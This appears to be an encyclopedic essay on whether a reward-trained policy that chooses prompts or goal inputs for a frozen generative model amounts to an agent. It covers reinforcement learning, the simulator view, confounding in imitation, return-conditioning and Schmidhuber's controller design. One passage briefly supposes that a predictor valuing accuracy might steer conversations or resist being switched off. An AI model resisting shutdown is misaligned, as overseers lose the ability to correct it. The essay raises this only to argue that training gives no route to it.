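# Whether a reinforcement learner that chooses goals turns a generative model into an agent

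## Generative models, reinforcement learning and the word "agent"

A generative model is a computer model that has learned the patterns in text, images or other data well enough to produce new examples. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns what to do by trial and error, using numerical scores called rewards. Engineers can combine the two by leaving a finished generative model unchanged and adding a second, smaller system that learns from rewards what to have it produce. Reinforcement learning researchers call anything that learns in this way an "agent". Philosophers use the same word for beings that act, and they disagree about what acting requires. Whether the combined system is an agent therefore depends both on how its parts work and on what the word means.

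### Generative models and prompts

Formally, a generative model is a probability distribution p(x | context): for a given context, it assigns a probability to every possible output x. In a language model the contexts and outputs are strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model handles a long output one token at a time. For a context c, the probability of a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product:

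p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that can do one thing, give probabilities for the next token, can thus give a probability for a whole page.

The model is trained on existing text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. To produce new text, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The same context can therefore lead to different texts.

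The prompt is the context that a user or another program supplies. Changing it changes the output but not the model's weights. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese". A large enough model continues with "fromage" without being retrained to translate. The textbook treats the model as a memoryless function from prompt to answer, so anything that should influence the answer, including the earlier part of a conversation, has to be in the prompt. A prompt can also make the model simulate a character with its own aims, such as the burglar in a crime story, but that character is distinct from the model that writes the lines.

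### Learning from answers and learning from scores

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to explain how reinforcement learning differs from the more common supervised learning. In training, AlexNet received a picture and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training program then gave it the correct label as feedback and adjusted its weights to make that label more probable. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture it received next.

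Next-token training also works this way. The feedback is the actual next token, and the model's guess doesn't affect which passage it is given next. When people later use the model to write, its outputs become its inputs, token by token, but Butlin points out that nothing in this kind of training could have taught it to exploit that.

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and responds with an action. Its environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The learner's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return. The reward doesn't indicate which action would have been best. Each action also affects the next state,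 so a good policy has to take into account later rewards as well as the immediate one.

A small example shows how a learner can discover this. Suppose it starts in a hallway. The left door leads to a coin worth 1, which ends the episode. The right door leads to an empty room, worth nothing, and a further door in that room leads to a prize worth 10, which also ends the episode. Going left earns more at once, and going right earns more in the end. Q-learning, the method behind a system that reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

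R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. If γ is 1 and all the estimates start at 0, the error is 0 on the learner's first trip through the right door, so it learns nothing there. Then it takes the prize, the error is 10, and the estimate for the prize door goes up. On its next trip from the hallway into the empty room, the error for the right door is positive too, because the room now contains a door with a high estimate, and so credit moves one step backwards. After enough trips the learner prefers the right door, which gives no reward itself and has only instrumental value, meaning value for what it makes possible later.

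If we remove the empty room and put both prizes directly behind the hallway doors, the task becomes a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The environment rewards each choice at once, and the choice has no effect on what the learner faces next. The learner must still find out by trial which option brings the most reward, and the best option may depend on a situation that changes each time. Researchers study bandit problems as part of reinforcement learning, so a system can learn from reward without ever meeting a case in which an action has instrumental value, that is, value for setting up a later reward. Butlin, who ties agency to a way of learning that is sensitive to such value, concludes that systems built for bandit problems are in general not agents.

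### How the parts fit together

In the combined system, the *generator* is the generative model, whose weights stay fixed, and the *selector* is the added policy, which learns from reward. The *goal input* is whatever the selector passes to the generator. It may be a prompt or the name of a goal. With other kinds of generator, it may be a target return (the total reward that the output should be typical of), a vector of random-looking numbers from which the generator builds its output, or a change to the generator's internal activations.

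The system could, for example, play a text adventure game. The game describes a locked door and a desk, and this description is the state. The selector takes in the state and chooses the goal input "search the desk". The generator turns that into a command the game accepts, such as "open drawer". The game returns a new description, which mentions a key, and a reward of 0. Some moves later the door opens and the reward is 1. The training program uses that reward to adjust the selector, which becomes more likely to choose "search the desk" when the state includes a locked door. The program does not change the generator, which would still write the same commands for the same goal inputs.

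A formula makes the division of labour plain. Write π(g | s) for the probability that the selector chooses goal input g in state s, and p(x | g, s) for the probability that the generator then produces output x, with the state included for designs in which the generator sees it as well. The combined system produces x in state s with probability

P(x | s) = Σ π(g | s) p(x | g, s), summed over all goal inputs g.

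From the game's side, this is just another policy. Reward changes only the first factor, so the selector can make some of the generator's possible outputs common and others rare, but it cannot obtain an output that the generator would never give for any available goal input. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually count everything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment. By that convention, the selector's action is the goal input, and its environment includes both the generator and the game.

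Two similar designs are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, developers apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself, as OpenAI did when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the reward changes the generator's own weights. Developers often do this, and many generators now in use have been trained this way, so a generator that is fixed today may still have learned from reward in the past. The second design is the *harness*, van Duijn and colleagues' name for ordinary program code that wraps around a language model, builds its prompts, calls outside tools and feeds the results back in. A harness can run entirely on rules written by a programmer. The selector is the special case of a harness in which reward has shaped the choice of what to ask.

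### Three uses of "agent"

In reinforcement learning, an "agent" is whatever sends actions to an environment and receives states and rewards from it, whether that is a small table of numbers or a large neural network. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment, such as the bandit problem, but no standard model of an agent. The field's notion of a goal is also minimal. According to the "reward hypothesis", all goals and purposes amount to maximising expected total reward. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that this works only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. No single reward signal can therefore capture the aims of a person who thinks that happiness and justice have no common scale.

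The label "agent" still carries suggestions. The online essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* compares using it to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before the investigation, and recommends the neutral word "policy" until someone has looked at how the system works. Readers replied that the textbook term is too well established to drop and that adding a warning would be enough. One reply argued that a policy is only a function and so cannot act, and that the candidate for agency is a system that runs the policy repeatedly with its inputs and outputs connected to something. If that is right, the running combined system may be a candidate, but a selector stored on a disk is not.

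Language models have made the word "agent" even vaguer. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that many applications built on them are described as "AI agents", with no agreement on what that means. Van Duijn and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which agents act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy. A selector meets that definition while it is learning, but seems to stop meeting it once its developers end the training and only run it. That is an odd result if the selector behaves the same on the day after training as on the last day of training.

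Philosophers who write about minimal agency want to know the least that a system must have to count as an agent. A glacier acts on its surroundings but has no function. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but as Butlin remarks, it is not an agent either. Accounts differ over what else an agent needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal. Bacteria meet this definition, but existing machines do not, because it also requires an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, the New York University philosopher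 Jeff Sebo requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Facal's summary does not mention metabolism. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference, so there is no absolute answer to whether a thermostat or a robot has it.

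When people call adult humans agents, they usually mean fuller agency. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard view, an agent is something that can act intentionally. The most common theory of intentional action says that beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the action in the right way. Some philosophers require more of persons. Harry Frankfurt held that persons also have desires about their desires, such as the desire to be rid of a craving. In Facal's account of the symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, and Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected that AI systems receive their goals from outside, whereas an agent pursues its own ends. Sebo warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose ends also come in part from biology and upbringing. His reply counts against anyone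 who requires goals with no outside source, but it gives less support to the agency of a selector whose entire goal is a number that an engineer chose.

### Sufficient, necessary, or neither

In the reinforcement-learning sense, the selector is an agent by definition, because it fills the role that the framework calls "agent". Anyone who agrees with Cossette-Lefebvre can conclude almost as easily that it is not an agent in the fuller sense, since someone else wrote its reward. Whether it has minimal agency is an open question with two parts.

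If adding a selector is sufficient, then joining any generator that is not an agent to a policy that learns from reward to choose its goal inputs produces at least a minimal agent. One counterexample would refute this, and an obvious place to look is a selector that only ever faces a bandit problem. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* criticises the label but leans towards the view that reinforcement learning is "a way of tying together pretrained cognition into agentic goal pursuit", though it treats this as something to establish by evidence.

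A selector trained by reinforcement learning may not be necessary for agency. Without any training by reward, a programmer could write a harness that prompts a generator in a loop, or a planning routine that uses the generator's predictions to compare courses of action. If either of those is a minimal agent, then learning to choose goals is at most one route to agency among several. If some combined system does qualify, the agent could be the selector, the generator or the two running together, and only the selector learned from the reward.

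## What a predictor does, and why acting on its predictions is different from pursuing a goal

Adding a selector could not turn a generator into an agent if the generator already pursued goals. Language models can write text that looks purposeful. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler who has to cross a border, a model may work out whom to bribe, in what order, and what to try if a guard refuses. If the next paragraph describes a rock rolling down a hillside, the same weights produce it by the same procedure.

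### Goals in the text

On the *simulator* view of language models, the smuggler has a goal but the model does not. The model supplies a rule for getting from the text so far to the next token, and the smuggler is a simulated character whose story unfolds under that rule. Similarly, the laws of physics govern both a fox and a rock, and the fox's pursuit of a rabbit does not give those laws a goal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this view by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in which the model portrays a weighted mixture of all the characters who would fit the text so far.

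How developers train these models gives some reason to distinguish prediction from pursuing a goal. Training makes the token that actually came next more probable, whether it helped the smuggler or landed him in prison. If the story follows the pattern of pride before a fall, the best prediction is the fall. A good predictor can therefore portray skilful or hopeless characters with any aims. It can portray two characters with opposite aims in one scene, and stop portraying both when the chapter ends.

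Critics of the word "simulator" object that it wrongly suggests the network predicts text by running a model of the writer forward in time. Suppose a web page gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer probably picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the product first, so predicting the rest requires the much harder step of factoring it, and re-enacting the writer's thinking would not help. Some people who took the word literally also inferred that language models could never outperform the humans they imitate, but models have since done so on a number of tasks.

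Defenders reply that it is the text that moves forward step by step, and that their view makes no claim about what happens inside the network. This thesis is weaker, but it still means that we can't infer a purpose in the generator from a character's purposeful talk. It doesn't show that the generator has no purposes. It also best fits models trained only to predict the next token, whereas modern training, as *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* (2025) points out, goes on to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

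### Whether prediction is itself a goal

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the generator might have a goal, which is to predict well. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Predicting the tokens that arrive does not influence them. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and argues that a system without a goal has no standard for judging one thing better to say than another.

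One of Patel's two replies was that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, which his follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describes as an episode that lasts a single token. The reply has some merit, because a developer could in principle train a predictor by rewarding its guesses and get much the same model, though less efficiently. But an episode one token long is a bandit problem, in which no choice can set up a later reward. Prediction may therefore count as reinforcement learning, but the predictor still has nothing to pursue beyond its present guess.

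Patel's other reply was that a model good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the physical world, and that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. But Patel had raised the example to defend reinforcement learning on top of a language model, so Sutton's concession applies to a model with that further training and doesn't imply that next-token prediction is a goal.

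The difference is clearest in the steps a system takes only because they lead to something else. A policy that has learned to win a long game makes nearly all its moves for no immediate reward. A predictor takes no such steps in the world outside it. If it valued accurate predictions, we might expect it to steer conversations towards easily predicted passages, or to resist being switched off. It has no opportunity to learn either habit in training, because its predictions don't affect the text it receives. We could still describe the predictor as maximising a utility function that values accurate prediction, but that would explain no more of its behaviour than saying that it predicts. A character it simulates can still plan ten moves ahead. Nor does this rule out a predictor acquiring aims of its own, but ordinary next-token training has no obvious way of rewarding them.

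Sutton's remark is true of a model in training. But once a program samples tokens from the model and sends them to a game, a trading account or a reader, those tokens change the world.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work out what goes wrong when we connect a predictor's guesses to the world. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. Write Θ for the number of the box that holds the prize, A for the box that someone opens and O for the reward, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box:

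P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

An expert, who knows where the prize is, always opens the right box. Somebody records many rounds of this but writes down only the box opened and the reward, leaving out Θ. Half the records read "box 1, +1" and the other half "box 2, +1". A model trained on them learns the following, and as a description of the records it is perfect:

P(A = 1) = 1/2, P(O = +1 | A = 1) = 1, and the same for box 2

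As long as the model only watches the expert, its predictions are right. Before the expert moves, either box is equally likely. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The first 1 in the numerator is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in it. The 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2.

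Suppose the model now takes the expert's place. A program samples a box from P(A), adds the result, such as "box 1", to the sequence, and has the model predict the reward. The model applies the same rule as before and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, as it would have for box 2. But the box was chosen by a coin toss, which has no effect on where the prize is.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a). Choosing without knowledge of Θ leaves the probabilities for Θ where they were, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) is still 1/2. The chance of the prize is then an average over the two places it could be:

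P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Conditioning on the choice gives an expected reward of +1. Intervening gives (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × −1) = 0, which is the average reward the model would get if it played for a long time.

The model makes this mistake because every action in its records came from someone who knew Θ. Those actions are evidence about where the prize is, and a model that ignored the evidence would be a worse predictor. When the program appends the model's own choice to the sequence, nothing distinguishes that token from one the expert produced. In statistical terms, Θ is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the reward, but it doesn't cause the model's own action. Similarly, a street full of open umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but you learn nothing about the weather by opening one yourself. Ortega and colleagues mention a hypothesis from neuroscience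 that brains do mark their own actions, by sending a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

A bigger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model already fits its data perfectly and the data don't determine the right answer. If the expert instead opened a box at random and a stagehand then slipped the prize into that box, the records would be identical, half "box 1, +1" and half "box 2, +1". But in that game, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) would be 1. To tell the two games apart, one has to know which variable causes which, and this can't be determined from the frequencies in the records.

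The error can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues also built a slot-machine task with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. In two of the three runs where it conditioned on its own past pulls, it kept returning to a wrong arm. In all three runs where it treated those pulls as interventions, it explored more widely and came to favour the best arm.

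Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best arm (0.75 against 0.25), so the odds on arm 3, relative to any other arm, ought to fall to a third of what they were. But a model that conditions on its own pull also treats it as evidence, as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other given arm (0.6 against 0.1), so the pull multiplies the odds by six and the failure divides them by three, doubling them overall. If all five arms looked equally good at the start, the model's probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3, even though the arm has just failed.

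A language model can make the same mistake with facts. Douglas and colleagues imagine one answering a question about a research paper whose author it can't identify. It guesses "Maxwell", and the name becomes part of its context. In its training texts, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model predicts later tokens as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

### Asking for success

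One might try to fix this by asking the model for a good outcome. Since a goal input can be a target return, we could tell the generator that the reward will be +1 and let it fill in the action that goes with it.

Asking for +1 changes nothing in the prize-or-frog game, because every record already ends in +1 and P(A = 1 | O = +1) is still 1/2. The generator picks a box at random, as the informed expert would appear to do to an outside observer. It predicts +1 but gets 0 on average. Including some rounds in which the expert slipped up wouldn't help, because asking for +1 selects only the rounds in which the expert's knowledge led to the prize. Ortega and colleagues trace the failure to the request itself. Choosing the goal is also an action, so conditioning on a high return that someone typed in, as if it had been observed, brings in false information about Θ.

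The best-known model that works by such requests is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it is a language-model architecture trained on recorded episodes, which its developers write out as sequences:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action and R̂ is the *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come in the episode. In training, the developers can calculate R̂ from the rewards recorded in the rest of the episode. At run time those rewards haven't happened yet, so an operator supplies a number, usually a high one. If the operator asks for 10 and the first action brings a reward of 3, the next request is for 7. The model produces the kind of action that came before returns of that size in its data, and never learns to estimate which action would bring the most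 reward.

Randomness can cause trouble too, even without hidden knowledge. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. In the records, every episode with a return of 5 began with the gamble. A model asked for 5 will therefore always gamble, and will average half the reward of the safe action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the Decision Transformer behaves this way in a simple gambling task, even with unlimited data. The survey also cites a proof of the conditions return-conditioning needs to find the best policy, including an environment with almost no randomness.

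*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) proposes a remedy called ESPER. It groups similar episodes and labels each with its group's average return, so that a lucky win no longer counts as a sign of good play. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a randomised opponent, the model's returns came much closer to those requested.

Still, asking for success can help. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that it never makes a policy less likely to succeed, provided that success is binary and the model learns the conditional probabilities exactly. The improvement can be small. Take two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a policy that pulls each half the time. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the improvement from always pulling the better arm. In the gambling example,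 asking for a return of 5 makes that return more likely, consistent with the theorem, but lowers the average return because "a return of 5" was a poor proxy for what the operator wanted. Russo warns about this kind of mismatch when people define success as reaching a threshold return.

The theorem does not apply to the prize-or-frog game, because it assumes that whoever produced the records chose each action based on the state that the model also sees. The expert's inside knowledge violates that assumption, and imitating the expert's successes lowers the success rate from 100% to 50%.

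A further problem arises even with no hidden knowledge and no luck in the moves. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race. A runner can take the ridge or the forest. On the ridge there is a second fork, where one way leads to a certain reward and the other into a chasm. In the forest both ways lead slowly to the finish, and the runner gets the reward with probability 3/4. Suppose the model learned from runners who chose at random at every fork. Of those who took the ridge, half got the reward, against three quarters of those who took the forest. Conditioned on the reward, the model therefore takes the ridge with probability

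(1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.4

and the forest with probability 0.6. But the same model, once on the ridge, conditions on the reward again and always takes the safe way. For this runner the ridge is a sure thing. Choosing it every time would succeed every time, and the model succeeds 85% of the time.

Karwowski and Douglas call this *incoherence*. The model picks the action that would be promising if a random runner, rather than the model, made all the later choices. This may matter more to the question of agency than the lost 15% does. The ridge is worth taking only for what it lets the runner do next, so its value is instrumental. A model that only conditions on success misjudges that value because it doesn't account for its own later choices.

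### When the error disappears

If the model can see the hidden variable, the prize-or-frog error vanishes. Put a label on the correct box and record it, and the model learns to open the box with the label. Once Θ is known, the action has nothing left to reveal about it, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer:

P(O | Θ, A) = P(O | Θ, do(A))

The label need not be explicit. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible wherever the observations contain enough information to identify the task, and they think this is true of many practical domains. A long, detailed prompt may identify the task for a language model. They expect the error to matter when the context is sparse or ambiguous and the model cannot get more information.

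Several studies of imitation concentrate on the easier case. In a standard example, a car's dashboard shows a light whenever the brake is on, and a system learning from human drivers picks up the rule "brake when the light is on", confusing an effect of braking with a reason for it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that these studies assume the confounder is in the observations and then try to find it. The harder case is an expert's private knowledge, which is not in the observations.

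Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching for that harder case. After the model's choice takes effect, the expert reveals what the right move would have been, and the training program adjusts the model towards it. Because the model's own choices appear in its history without any connection to Θ, it learns to stop treating them as evidence. The method needs an expert throughout training. With only a fixed set of records, it fails as soon as the model picks a different box from the one in the record, because the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another record that begins with the other box doesn't solve this, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that record. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021.

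Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on the results of its own actions, without an expert. They tested this on a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five changed each time. The recorded players knew the whole code, so the lock always opened at their first attempt. A model trained on these records flipped the last five switches more or less blindly and predicted that the lock would open. The gap between its predictions and the truth was 1.39, and it fell to 0.18 after the model was retrained on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. Its rate of opening the lock hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, though a model that had never seen an expert managed only 0.05%. Retraining corrected the model's overconfident predictions but didn't supply the missing digits. The effect would be the same in the prize-or-frog game. Half of the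 model's own rounds end with a frog, so P(prize | a) falls to 1/2, but the model still has no information about where the prize is.

Retraining also helps with incoherence, and in this case it improves play. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, asked it for wins, and had it play against random moves. When it moved first, its average score was 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, the score was 0.83. They prove that repeating the cycle leads in the limit to an optimal policy, as long as the starting policy gives every action some chance. In the experiment, however, their measure of incoherence for games in which the model moved first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63.

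This retraining adds the consequences of the model's own actions, which prediction from a fixed record lacks. Reinforcement learning includes them from the start. Ortega and colleagues note that researchers in that field keep the learner outside the probability model, so an action only determines which distribution of outcomes applies and is never evidence about hidden causes. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explicitly assumes this rule in its proofs, so actions that the policy generates do not update the probabilities of the hidden variable. A selector added to the prize-or-frog game would learn from the boxes it had caused to be opened, and would come to value each at 0, whatever the generator predicted.

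## How a learned selector is attached to a generative model

Learning from its own trials protects a selector from the prize-or-frog error, but it is slow. In a text adventure, a learner with no knowledge of English would have to type random letters for a very long time before it produced "open drawer". The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. A generator has already learned a great deal from existing data, so the selector only has to learn from reward how to use the generator.

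### A small controller and a large model

*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) describes a design of this kind with two neural networks. The large one, M, is a world model that learns to predict the system's next inputs, including rewards, from past inputs and actions. The small one, C, is a controller that learns from reward. Both are recurrent, meaning each network's activations at one step feed into its next step and serve as its memory.

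Training alternates between the two. The training program freezes M's weights, runs C through a trial and adjusts C's weights to raise its expected reward. It then unfreezes M, retrains it on the longer record in what Schmidhuber calls a "sleep phase", and starts again. Without the freeze, C would be learning to use a model that kept changing. While M is frozen, the two networks follow these rules:

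c_{t+1} = F(c_t, m_t, e_t; w_C, w_M)

m_{t+1} = G(m_t, c_t; w_M)

Here c_t and m_t are the states of C and M at time t, e_t is the input from the environment, and w_C and w_M are the weights. The functions F and G compute each network's next state. Reward changes only w_C. Part of c_t is C's action on the environment, and another part can be a query, a pattern of activations that feeds into M. If c_t contains a query, the second rule makes m_{t+1} depend on it. The first rule then makes c_{t+2} depend on m_{t+1}, which contains the answer. C can repeat this cycle many times before it acts, and it can also shut out the environment's inputs so that M runs on queries alone.

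C is thus a selector, M is a generator, and the query is a goal input. M's answers go back to C, which takes the action itself, whereas in the text adventure the generator's output is the command that the game receives.

Schmidhuber's earlier systems, from 1990, used the model M as a stand-in for the environment and planned by simulating possible futures one step at a time. This works well only where events are nearly deterministic, and it also simulates irrelevant detail. In the 2015 design, the controller C learns for itself how to use M. It might learn to activate a unit in M that represents some abstract feature of a situation and read off what usually follows, without simulating the steps in between.

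*World Models* (2018) describes a simpler system that also pairs a large model with a small controller. The controller is a single linear layer, which multiplies a compressed image and M's memory by a table of weights to get an action. It reads M's memory but sends M no separate queries, so it is less of a selector than the C of 2015. *World Models* explains that keeping the controller small lets the training program work out which choices earned the reward within a small search space, while the large model supplies the capacity. The 2015 system keeps C small for the same reason.

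### Why the search can be short

Schmidhuber's argument for the design comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose p is the program stored in M's weights and q is a program that solves C's task. K(q | p) is then the length of the shortest program that produces q when it can use p. If M already contains most of what q needs, K(q | p) is small, because C only has to specify which parts of M to use and how. A search that tries short, fast programs first will then find a solution early.

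Using M can greatly reduce the number of programs to search. Suppose a solution from scratch takes 200 bits, but a program that gets it out of M takes only 20. There are about 10⁶⁰ programs of 200 bits and about a million of 20 bits. Real training methods don't try every program in turn, so these numbers only illustrate why length matters so much.

Schmidhuber's example is a robot that has to put toys in boxes. M has learned to predict videos of people doing this. A robot's arm is quite unlike a human one, but M may have units that track how hands and elbows move whatever the size of the arm. C could learn to use those units.

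The argument holds only if M contains information about the task, C can extract it quickly, and C is small compared with M. Schmidhuber concedes that M may be hard for C to exploit in some applications, in which case C can learn to ignore M by setting the connections to zero. *On Learning to Think* reports no experiments with the new design, but it cites an earlier system, without neural networks, in which reusing code from old solutions made the search for new ones a thousand times faster.

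An experiment in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) also supports the claim that stored knowledge shortens the search. In a simple grid world with rare rewards, policies that started from scratch learned nothing, with or without "thought" actions. A pretrained policy learned quickly with thought actions and much more slowly without them. The experiment does not support the further claim that the learner should be a separate, small network.

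If Schmidhuber is right, nearly all of the combined system's information about the world could be in the generative model, which was not trained on reward, and the selector could be too simple to do much by itself.

### The prompt engineer and the single network

Schmidhuber later called C the "reinforcement learning prompt engineer", a name that Boston Global Forum's *Learning to Think* (2025) repeats in a note on the idea's tenth anniversary. The name describes C's role well, although C's queries are activation patterns, not sentences. In a post reproduced in wiert.me's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on X*, Schmidhuber wrote that the AI company DeepSeek uses elements of this design and of a 2018 refinement.

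In *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber (2018) proposed merging the two networks into a single network called ONE. A copy of ONE learns a new skill by trial and error, using rewards. The training program records what the successful copy did, then retrains ONE to reproduce those recordings along with recordings of its older skills. At the same time, ONE learns to predict all the inputs it has received, including those from failed trials. An extra input specifies which task to perform.

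Reward affects ONE indirectly, by determining which behaviour it copies. After ONE has copied that behaviour, no separate selector remains, and ONE uses the same weights to predict and to act. Training DeepSeek-R1 on reward also changed the model's own weights, so it is closer to ONE than to a small controller attached to a frozen model.

### The generator as part of the environment

The general form doesn't depend on Schmidhuber's networks. With w for the selector's weights, the earlier formula for the combined system becomes:

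P_w(x | s) = Σ π_w(g | s) p(x | g, s)

Training should adjust w to increase the expected return, J(w). The probability of an episode is the product of the probability of its starting state and, for every step t,

π_w(g_t | s_t) × p(x_t | g_t, s_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, x_t)

The three factors belong to the selector, the generator and the environment, where T gives the probability of the next state. J(w) is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return R. To find how J changes with w, we need the gradient of each probability, and calculus gives ∇P = P × ∇log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the generator's and environment's terms drop out because they don't contain w. What remains is the policy gradient:

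∇J(w) = E[ R × Σ ∇log π_w(g_t | s_t) ], summed over the steps t

The generator affects which episodes occur and their returns, but the training program doesn't need the generator's probabilities. It runs an episode, records the goal inputs and the return, and makes those goal inputs more likely in proportion to the return. Averaged over many episodes, these adjustments follow the gradient of expected return, so the generator can be a black box. *RLPE* (2026), for example, trains one language model to write prompts for a second model that it can only query.

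*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to robots. Its generator starts with a vector of random numbers and refines it, step by step, into a movement. The same vector in the same situation always gives the same movement. Normally a program draws the vector at random, but here a selector chooses it. The paper treats the generator as "simply part of the environment", which amounts to defining a new decision problem whose actions are goal inputs:

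T′(s′ | s, g) = Σ p(x | g, s) T(s′ | s, x) and r′(s, g) = Σ p(x | g, s) r(s, x), summed over all outputs x

Here T′ gives the next state and r′ the expected reward for sending g in state s. The new problem has the same form as the old one, so almost any reinforcement-learning method can solve it. The method needs no access to the generator's weights, so it could in principle work on a company's private model through its public interface.

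Engineers can treat the same generator as entirely part of the selector's environment or put part of it under the selector's control. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the generator takes 28 random numbers and the selector controls only the eight combinations of them that most affect the robot's movement. A program draws the rest at random for each request, and the selector's learning method treats them as randomness in the environment.

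### What a selector cannot obtain

Since P_w(x | s) is a weighted average of the probabilities p(x | g, s), it can't exceed the largest of them. If three prompts make the generator write "open drawer" 2%, 10% and 30% of the time, a selector can get that output at most 30% of the time. A selector can obtain any output except those with zero probability under every prompt.

The limit applies to each output separately, so a selector can still put together a sequence that the generator would almost never produce unprompted. If a task takes five commands and the generator writes each one 1% of the time unprompted, it will complete the sequence on average once in ten billion attempts. If the selector's prompts raise the probability of each command to 90%, the generator will complete the sequence 59% of the time.

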